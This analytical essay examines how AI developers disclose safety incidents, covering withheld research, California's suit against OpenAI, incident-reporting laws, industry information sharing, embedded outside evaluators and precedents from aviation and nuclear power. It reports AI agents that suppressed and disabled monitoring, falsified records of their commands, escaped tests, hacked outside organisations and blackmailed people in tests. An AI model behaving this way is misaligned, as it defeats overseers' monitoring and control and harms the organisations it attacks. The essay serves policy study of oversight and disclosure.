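Much unpublished safety work probably stays private for more ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure to fix the next model may not have the time. Small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper, even if together they make a model much safer. The essay suggests that these reasons explain most unpublished work, but it also describes several incentives for "safety hoarding", or holding back important safety research for commercial gain.

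Reputation is one reason to withhold safety work. A company benefits from being known as the only safe developer, and loses that distinction if its rivals can copy its methods. It may also want to avoid drawing attention to a problem it has not solved, or to a solution it considers too expensive to use. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution.

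The evidence that this happens is thin and mixed. It consists of recollections from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and no one has counted the unpublished papers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the work on catastrophic risks was published, though he warned that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said they were fairly free to publish but had to weigh the effort and, according to one of them, the commercial cost.

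Companies have some reason to think that the public punishes candour. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and had contacted the authorities about supposed wrongdoing, many news stories cast Claude as a villain. One commenter on the essay thought it sad that Anthropic had suffered for publishing what others kept quiet. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present some of this behaviour as a feature. A third disagreed, quoting the company's description of it as "concerning". Such publicity may well make other companies more reluctant to publish, but it is no reason for the public to accept less information, because people have an interest in knowing about incidents that would lower their opinion of a company.

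The second incentive is competition. If governments tighten the rules, a company that already has good safety methods can comply sooner than its rivals. Safer models can also be more useful, since customers do not want an agent that cheats on its tasks. The essay compares this with self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Meanwhile, several companies' cars were collecting much the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area.

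One reply to the essay raises a good objection to this comparison. Customers will pay for a car that is less likely to crash with them in it, but the risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever developer they choose. Customers therefore have little reason to reward a developer for reducing that risk, and the developer has little to gain from keeping the research secret. On this view, companies would withhold their work on everyday faults but share their work on preventing catastrophes.

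The essay's author answered that the two are hard to separate. An agent that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes is both an expense and a warning of something worse. The July agents support this answer, because a business would not want to buy an agent that abandons its task to attack someone else, whether or not the business worries about human extinction.

Withholding safety work may have benefits. If a careless company cannot copy it from rivals, the company may have to hire its own safety team, which would understand the methods better and use up money that might have gone into more powerful models. But without rules or demanding customers to make it care about safety, the company could skip the work.

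Competition may justify keeping a new method private for a while, as in any industry. It can't easily justify hiding an incident, since a date, a victim and a rough description of what went wrong have little commercial value. In November 2026, when an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, TheWrap reported. He called for more transparency between competitors.

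### Liability and the California lawsuit

Companies may also stay quiet because whatever they publish could be used in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CNA describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta claims the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

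Some of the evidence in Bonta's complaint comes from OpenAI itself, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, the company reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If OpenAI had withheld these findings, Bonta would have had less evidence to cite.

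OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had given the public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing a list of the incidents with a description of each.

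Candour therefore seems to raise a company's legal exposure in one respect, by giving an opponent evidence. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for saying too little. His office says the company has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In the complaint, the state describes what it received under subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and some redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026, citing CyberScoop). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

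The claim that OpenAI misled the public also depends on a gap between what it said about its testing and what was happening. A company that promptly admits its failures leaves a smaller gap. So a frank report might strengthen the state's case on nuisance but weaken its case on deception, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The fines alone are unlikely to sway a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. Bonta has also asked for the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct and for court orders that would change how OpenAI builds and tests its models, either of which could cost far more than the fines.

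One lawsuit can't show whether courts treat open companies worse than secretive ones. OpenAI had the most serious known incident and a long public record of it, and it complains that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Anthropic disclosed its first incidents within a week, but in September Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Google said nothing for seven weeks, and no state had sued it over its break-ins when Bonta filed his case. A cautious company lawyer could take that as a reason to stay silent, but Google may have avoided a suit only because Gemini appears to have done much less damage.

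OpenAI could not have avoided a lawsuit by staying silent, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and independent researchers have uncovered other incidents. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose what it has withheld. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

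A company can pay heavily when such records come out late, as General Motors did. It knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine on the road and disable its airbags, but took about ten years to recall the cars. According to the essay on closed-door research, it paid $625 million on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government. Much of that was the cost of the defect itself, but an earlier recall would have prevented some of the deaths and the resulting claims. Fear of liability is a good reason for a company to have lawyers check the wording of an incident report, and perhaps for lawmakers to limit how courts can use voluntary reports, but not for hiding the incident, because the people who could prevent the next one would not know that they needed to.

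## Telling regulators, rivals and outside evaluators instead of the public

A developer that doesn't want to make an incident public can report it confidentially to a regulator, a rival developer or an outside evaluator. Whether that is enough depends on who learns of the incident, how soon, whether they can act on it, and what they may publish afterwards.

### Legal duties to report incidents

The EU, California and New York all have rules on reporting AI incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

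| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How soon after discovery | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
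| Who can act | The European Commission can demand information and fine the developer | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| What the public gets | Nothing automatically | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office |

The EU's deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the report must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident,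 and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must also monitor news reports and research papers for incidents involving their models, and give outsiders a clear way to report one.

California's definition is narrow. Under SB 53, as the state passed it in 2025, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
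2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, so the main difference is now New York's shorter deadline.

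All three systems protect what companies submit. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. EU officials must protect trade secrets.

Developers had voluntarily promised very little of this kind of reporting. The Future of Life Institute reviewed their policies in 2025 and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones, and Google said it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Both promises concern a model's capabilities, so neither clearly covers a break-in that has already happened. Chinese rules from 2023 require companies to report incidents to the authorities,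 but they mainly concern unlawful content.

### Which 2026 incidents the rules would have covered

SB 53 probably covers few of the 2026 incidents. None of the known break-ins killed or injured anyone or did catastrophic damage, so only the fourth part of the definition could apply.

Among the break-ins, the attack on Hugging Face is the most likely to fit the definition. Some of the agents had falsified records of the commands they ran. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI's monitors, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that small experiments with transcripts did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts. That may fit the definition better, since those agents were not being tested.

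The incidents in Irregular's test environments fit less well. Claude and Gemini attacked real organisations through a connection that somebody had left open, and neither Anthropic nor Google has said that its model deceived the company to do so. The Medicare breach involved no known deception of OpenAI either.

The EU's rules are broader because they cover a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt. But they apply to models on the EU market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the rules did not apply at all. For the other incidents, a regulator would first have to decide whether downloading data from a small organisation counts as serious.

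Suppose the EU's five-day deadline had applied to every case:

- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI understood what had happened on 20 July, so its report would have been due on the 25th. It had told the public by then.
- **Anthropic's first three incidents.** The report would have been due on 29 July, a day before Anthropic published.
- **Google.** The report would have been due in early August, about six weeks before Google confirmed its incidents to the press.
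- **Medicare.** OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by the 17th. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 24 days after that.

A duty to report confidentially would therefore have made the most difference where companies stayed quiet. But an official in Brussels could not have repaired a portal in Canberra and would have had to pass on the warning. The victim and the developers of similar models are usually the people most able to act on an incident, and none of these laws requires companies to report to them first. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident.

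A regulator also needs to understand what it receives. Kolt and colleagues say a suitable government recipient should be able to protect the information, analyse it, use it to make policy and stay impartial, and they expect governments to need time to build these abilities. They suggest sending cybersecurity reports to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. California's emergency office can coordinate disaster response, but reading a million-token transcript requires different skills.

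### Whether near misses belong in a legal report

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four developers whose models broke into outside organisations in 2026. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on 12 May that year, argues for keeping legal reporting duties narrow. It recommends precise definitions with concrete thresholds, and would leave near misses and other early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing between companies.

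The Forum worries that officials with too many reports will overlook the serious ones, and that companies will interpret a vague definition in different ways. It also warns against deadlines so short that a company has to explain an incident before understanding it. Anthropic's mistaken first account of its break-ins supports this last concern. However, the EU's system already largely deals with it, because a developer can correct its first report in the updates due every four weeks.

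Kolt and colleagues would include near misses in reports to governments. The 2026 incidents support their view, since most did little damage but revealed a lot about how models behave. If reporting were required only above a threshold of harm, regulators would hear about such behaviour only after a more capable model had hurt someone. A shorter form for near misses would reduce the burden on officials while still keeping them informed.

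The Forum also recommends that telling a rival about a problem should not trigger a duty to tell the government. The fear that companies would otherwise share less with each other is reasonable. But a developer could then tell five competitors about a serious near miss without telling its regulator, which, unlike the competitors, has the power to make it change anything.

### What rival developers tell each other

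In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six companies in the pilot were the four named above plus Amazon and Microsoft. They may share three types of information:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as prompts that defeat the safety training
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- dangerous capabilities, including hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and autonomy

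The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A recipient may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company could use a rival's warning to improve its monitoring or design a better test, but not to make a more capable product.

In theory, this channel reaches the right people quickly. A safety engineer at Anthropic can do much more with a description of how OpenAI's agents escaped than a newspaper reader can. The Forum reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year, but it gives no example, number of exchanges or typical delay, so outsiders can't check whether the system works.

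The events of 2026 suggest that the system has gaps. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If OpenAI had sent a useful warning through the Forum in late May, when one of its teams already knew of the escapes, Anthropic might have found its first break-ins almost two months sooner. There is no public sign that OpenAI sent one, and its leaders may not have understood in May that they had something to report.

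The agreement's scope may also be part of the problem. An escape from a test could come under its categories for flaws or autonomy, but it has no separate category for incidents. It also doesn't cover how a company organises its tests, who reads the alerts, or whether staff repaired a fault properly. Failures in these areas were among the main causes of the July attack.

Sam Altman's remark in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic know little about each other's work suggests the same. TheWrap reported that he called the situation a "race dynamic in the fog of war". Anthropic was due to start trading on the stock market the next day, so a competitor stood to gain from casting doubt on its safety. Still, both companies had signed the Forum's agreement 20 months earlier. Either the agreement doesn't cover what Altman wanted to know, or the information isn't reaching him.

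The two companies had also been talking directly. In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asianet Newsable. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development.

CNN reported that those three developers were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces this idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police their own industry. Elon Musk suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models. Such testing would give rivals direct evidence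 about a model, but only once it was nearly ready for release, and the model behind most of the July attack was never meant to be released.

Developers acting in good faith also have reasons to limit what they share. Kolt and colleagues would reserve details of training for governments, but they admit that these details are hard to separate from information that could be shared more widely. A description of an advanced alignment technique helps rivals reduce a risk but also shows them how to build a better model.

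### The proposed antitrust exemption

Lehane said the three companies did not need an antitrust exemption for their talks. Dario Amodei has written that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". They may both be right, because they were talking about different things. An agreement among competitors to limit how fast they improve their products restricts competition, but warning each other about a security flaw generally does not.

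A proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would remove some of the doubt by letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An escape like the one in July would clearly be covered. Lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg.

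Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, saw only a slim chance of AI legislation before the end of the year, partly because Congress was likely to put military spending first after the November elections. That may matter less for this proposal than for others, since it was moving through Congress with a military bill.

An exemption would allow companies to share but wouldn't require them to. Google did not cite the law as a reason for staying quiet about its break-ins. The exemption would most help a company that wants to warn its rivals but whose lawyers are worried about the legal risk.

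### Outside evaluators before September 2026

Early outside tests were almost entirely confidential. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed to take its findings into account. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

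Outside evaluators gained more access over the next few years, mainly to models close to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders early versions of its models from GPT-4 onwards and having them test GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking and deception. Tests like these could not have revealed the events of May 2026, which happened while a model was still in training.

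Outside testing can also cause incidents. Irregular's exercises are the main example, and OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had gone beyond their limits in a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator that runs a powerful model on its own computers needs the same precautions as the developer, which is one reason to have evaluators work at the developer's offices instead.

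### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the arrangement has no end date. It is meant to let evaluators check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase from Amodei's essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

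Altman called employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would provide it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

For incidents, this kind of access has an advantage over the legal duties. A regulator learns what a company has found and decided to report, while an evaluator might see a problem before the company has recognised it. For example, an evaluator reading training records in May could have noticed agents leaving each other notes, even if nobody at OpenAI had thought it important.

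Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors represent a regulator and have legal authority, while METR is a nonprofit that needs a company's permission to enter. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell the company and perhaps the public, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection, telling Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as agreed standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that OpenAI supports, would provide part of this by requiring developers to admit outside evaluators.

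In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. His five principles for a federal law include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Such a law would also address the worry that a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators after an unflattering report.

### The terms OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

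METR and Redwood Research had already tried a form of embedded work at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, and the computers the researchers used never left the building.

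The two researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed.

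This is good evidence that confidential access can solve problems, since OpenAI could start repairs without waiting for a public report and attackers did not learn of the flaws first. Confidential access helped others less. Another developer with a similar monitoring system would have had no warning until October unless OpenAI told it privately, and the summary might not have had enough detail to help.

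OpenAI announced its first full set of embedded assessors on 16 November. thezvi reproduces the main terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Findings, after redactions |
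| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most precise. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that models do not do this under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo can study training data, unfinished versions of models and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. If it found one of the claims false, the finding would matter to every developer.

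METR will be able to choose what to look for in the training run and examine the records of what the model did and what the monitors reported. The July attack is a good reason to do this work, because the research model picked up its habits in training. But METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including a study of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

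Transluce's work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, which checks how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In the 2027 stage, Transluce also plans to look at how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

### Limits on access, independence and publication

According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unflattering. That promise is useful, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept it, because almost any internal record contains some intellectual property.

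The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

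WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Someone reading those messages might have connected the warning signs that separate teams at OpenAI saw before the July attack, but an assessor with only training records and a list of approved contacts would be less likely to connect them.

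OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Developers have legitimate reasons for some limits. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could pass trade secrets to competitors, and an evaluator who works at several developers could easily do so, even by accident.

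Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The comparison with an employee seems hard to defend, because employees can usually talk to colleagues without permission and keep their access for longer than six weeks. OpenAI could reasonably describe the November programme as a better version of its earlier outside testing.

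The four assessors also differ in independence. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Contract work can be just as useful for finding faults in training, but a favourable report from Apollo or METR deserves more weight than one from a company that mainly helps OpenAI improve its models.

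Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is an improvement on the summer pilot, but readers may still see a conclusion without the evidence behind it. The arrangement lets the public check OpenAI's claims only as far as people trust Apollo.

None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Amodei had put first among an embedded evaluator's jobs. They also don't make the assessor responsible for reporting incidents to the public, so if agents escaped again during one of these projects, the public would still depend mainly on OpenAI to announce it.

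### The White House Accord

Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (under its old name, xAI) made a weaker commitment, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
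2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

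The people who learn of a failure are therefore the company's own directors, who are better placed to act on it than a newspaper reader or a nonprofit. But none of the four layers involves telling the government, other developers or the public, and the accord sets no deadline. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings might become another way for rivals to exchange information.

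Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore comply by hiring a demanding evaluator for a year or by buying a quick review from a friendly consultant. OpenAI said that its November agreements also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI seems to have done what it promised under the accord, but it has not done what Altman pledged two weeks earlier.

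### How aviation handles confidential reports

Aviation has used confidential reporting for half a century. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding a similar approach clearance. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

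Partly in response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It works roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report of a dangerous situation to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish anyone.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender for more detail.
3. They remove names and anything else that would identify the sender.
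4. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it, such as the aviation regulator or an aircraft manufacturer.
5. They add many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

This system keeps the sender's identity confidential but publishes much of what happened. Under the AI arrangements, people usually know which company is involved, but few learn the facts. Advocates of confidential AI reporting can cite aviation as a model only if they also accept a public database. The alliance's SAFE proposal, modeled on NASA's system, is closer to the aviation approach than the Forum's agreement is.

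The evidence that the system reduced accidents is weaker than its reputation suggests. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines adopted better engines, better training and instruments that warn pilots about nearby mountains and other aircraft. The reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number could mean more danger or more willingness to report. The reports have helped people find and fix particular hazards, but nobody can say with much confidence how many crashes they prevented.

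Lehane has compared AI developers to airlines and aircraft makers, which have worked together on safety for decades while competing for customers. The comparison leaves out the government board that investigates airliner crashes in the United States and publishes its findings, whether or not the airline wants it to. Confidential reports supplement those findings with information about near misses. No comparable body investigates AI incidents, so a confidential system for AI would have to cover accidents as well as near misses.

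There are also too few frontier AI developers for anonymous reports to protect them as they protect pilots. A pilot whose name is removed from a report could be any of the thousands who fly the same aircraft, but readers would still know which developer was behind an account of 1,200 agents attacking Hugging Face. The aviation model might work better for individual employees, who could report a near miss at their own company to a neutral body without fear of dismissal.

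### Shared reviews at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry also set up its system after a warning failed to reach the plants that needed it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening before they brought the reactor under control. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but the warning did not go out in time. In 1979 the same type of failure led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

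American power companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Teams of its staff and experts from other plants visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and interview them. The institute gives the plant a confidential report and a rating. Chief executives learn at a private meeting how the other plants did. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

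This is perhaps the best precedent for embedded evaluators. The reviewers understand the work, and candour is easier because the report stays private. Companies also face pressure from peers and insurers to improve, which AI developers don't yet face.

The evidence is again suggestive. In the early 1980s, the typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by about 2000 it had fewer than one. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the reviews can't explain the whole drop. Several rounds of review also missed years of leaks at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid.

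American power companies mostly had local monopolies when they created the institute, so a company lost little by helping another run its plants better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a better method of controlling agents also improves the product. Nuclear reviewers could also compare a plant with known good practice, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Private nuclear review has also always been backed by a public regulator, which keeps its own inspectors at every American plant and can shut one down.

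David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and called for safeguards like those used in nuclear power. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

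Robinson's argument is mainly about how carefully a company operates. A company could report every incident to every regulator and rival and still run its tests carelessly. His comparison with nuclear power fits the first week of July well. After a serious failure, a nuclear operator may have to satisfy government inspectors before it restarts a reactor, whereas OpenAI's staff decided for themselves when to resume the hacking tests. Their repairs failed within a day.
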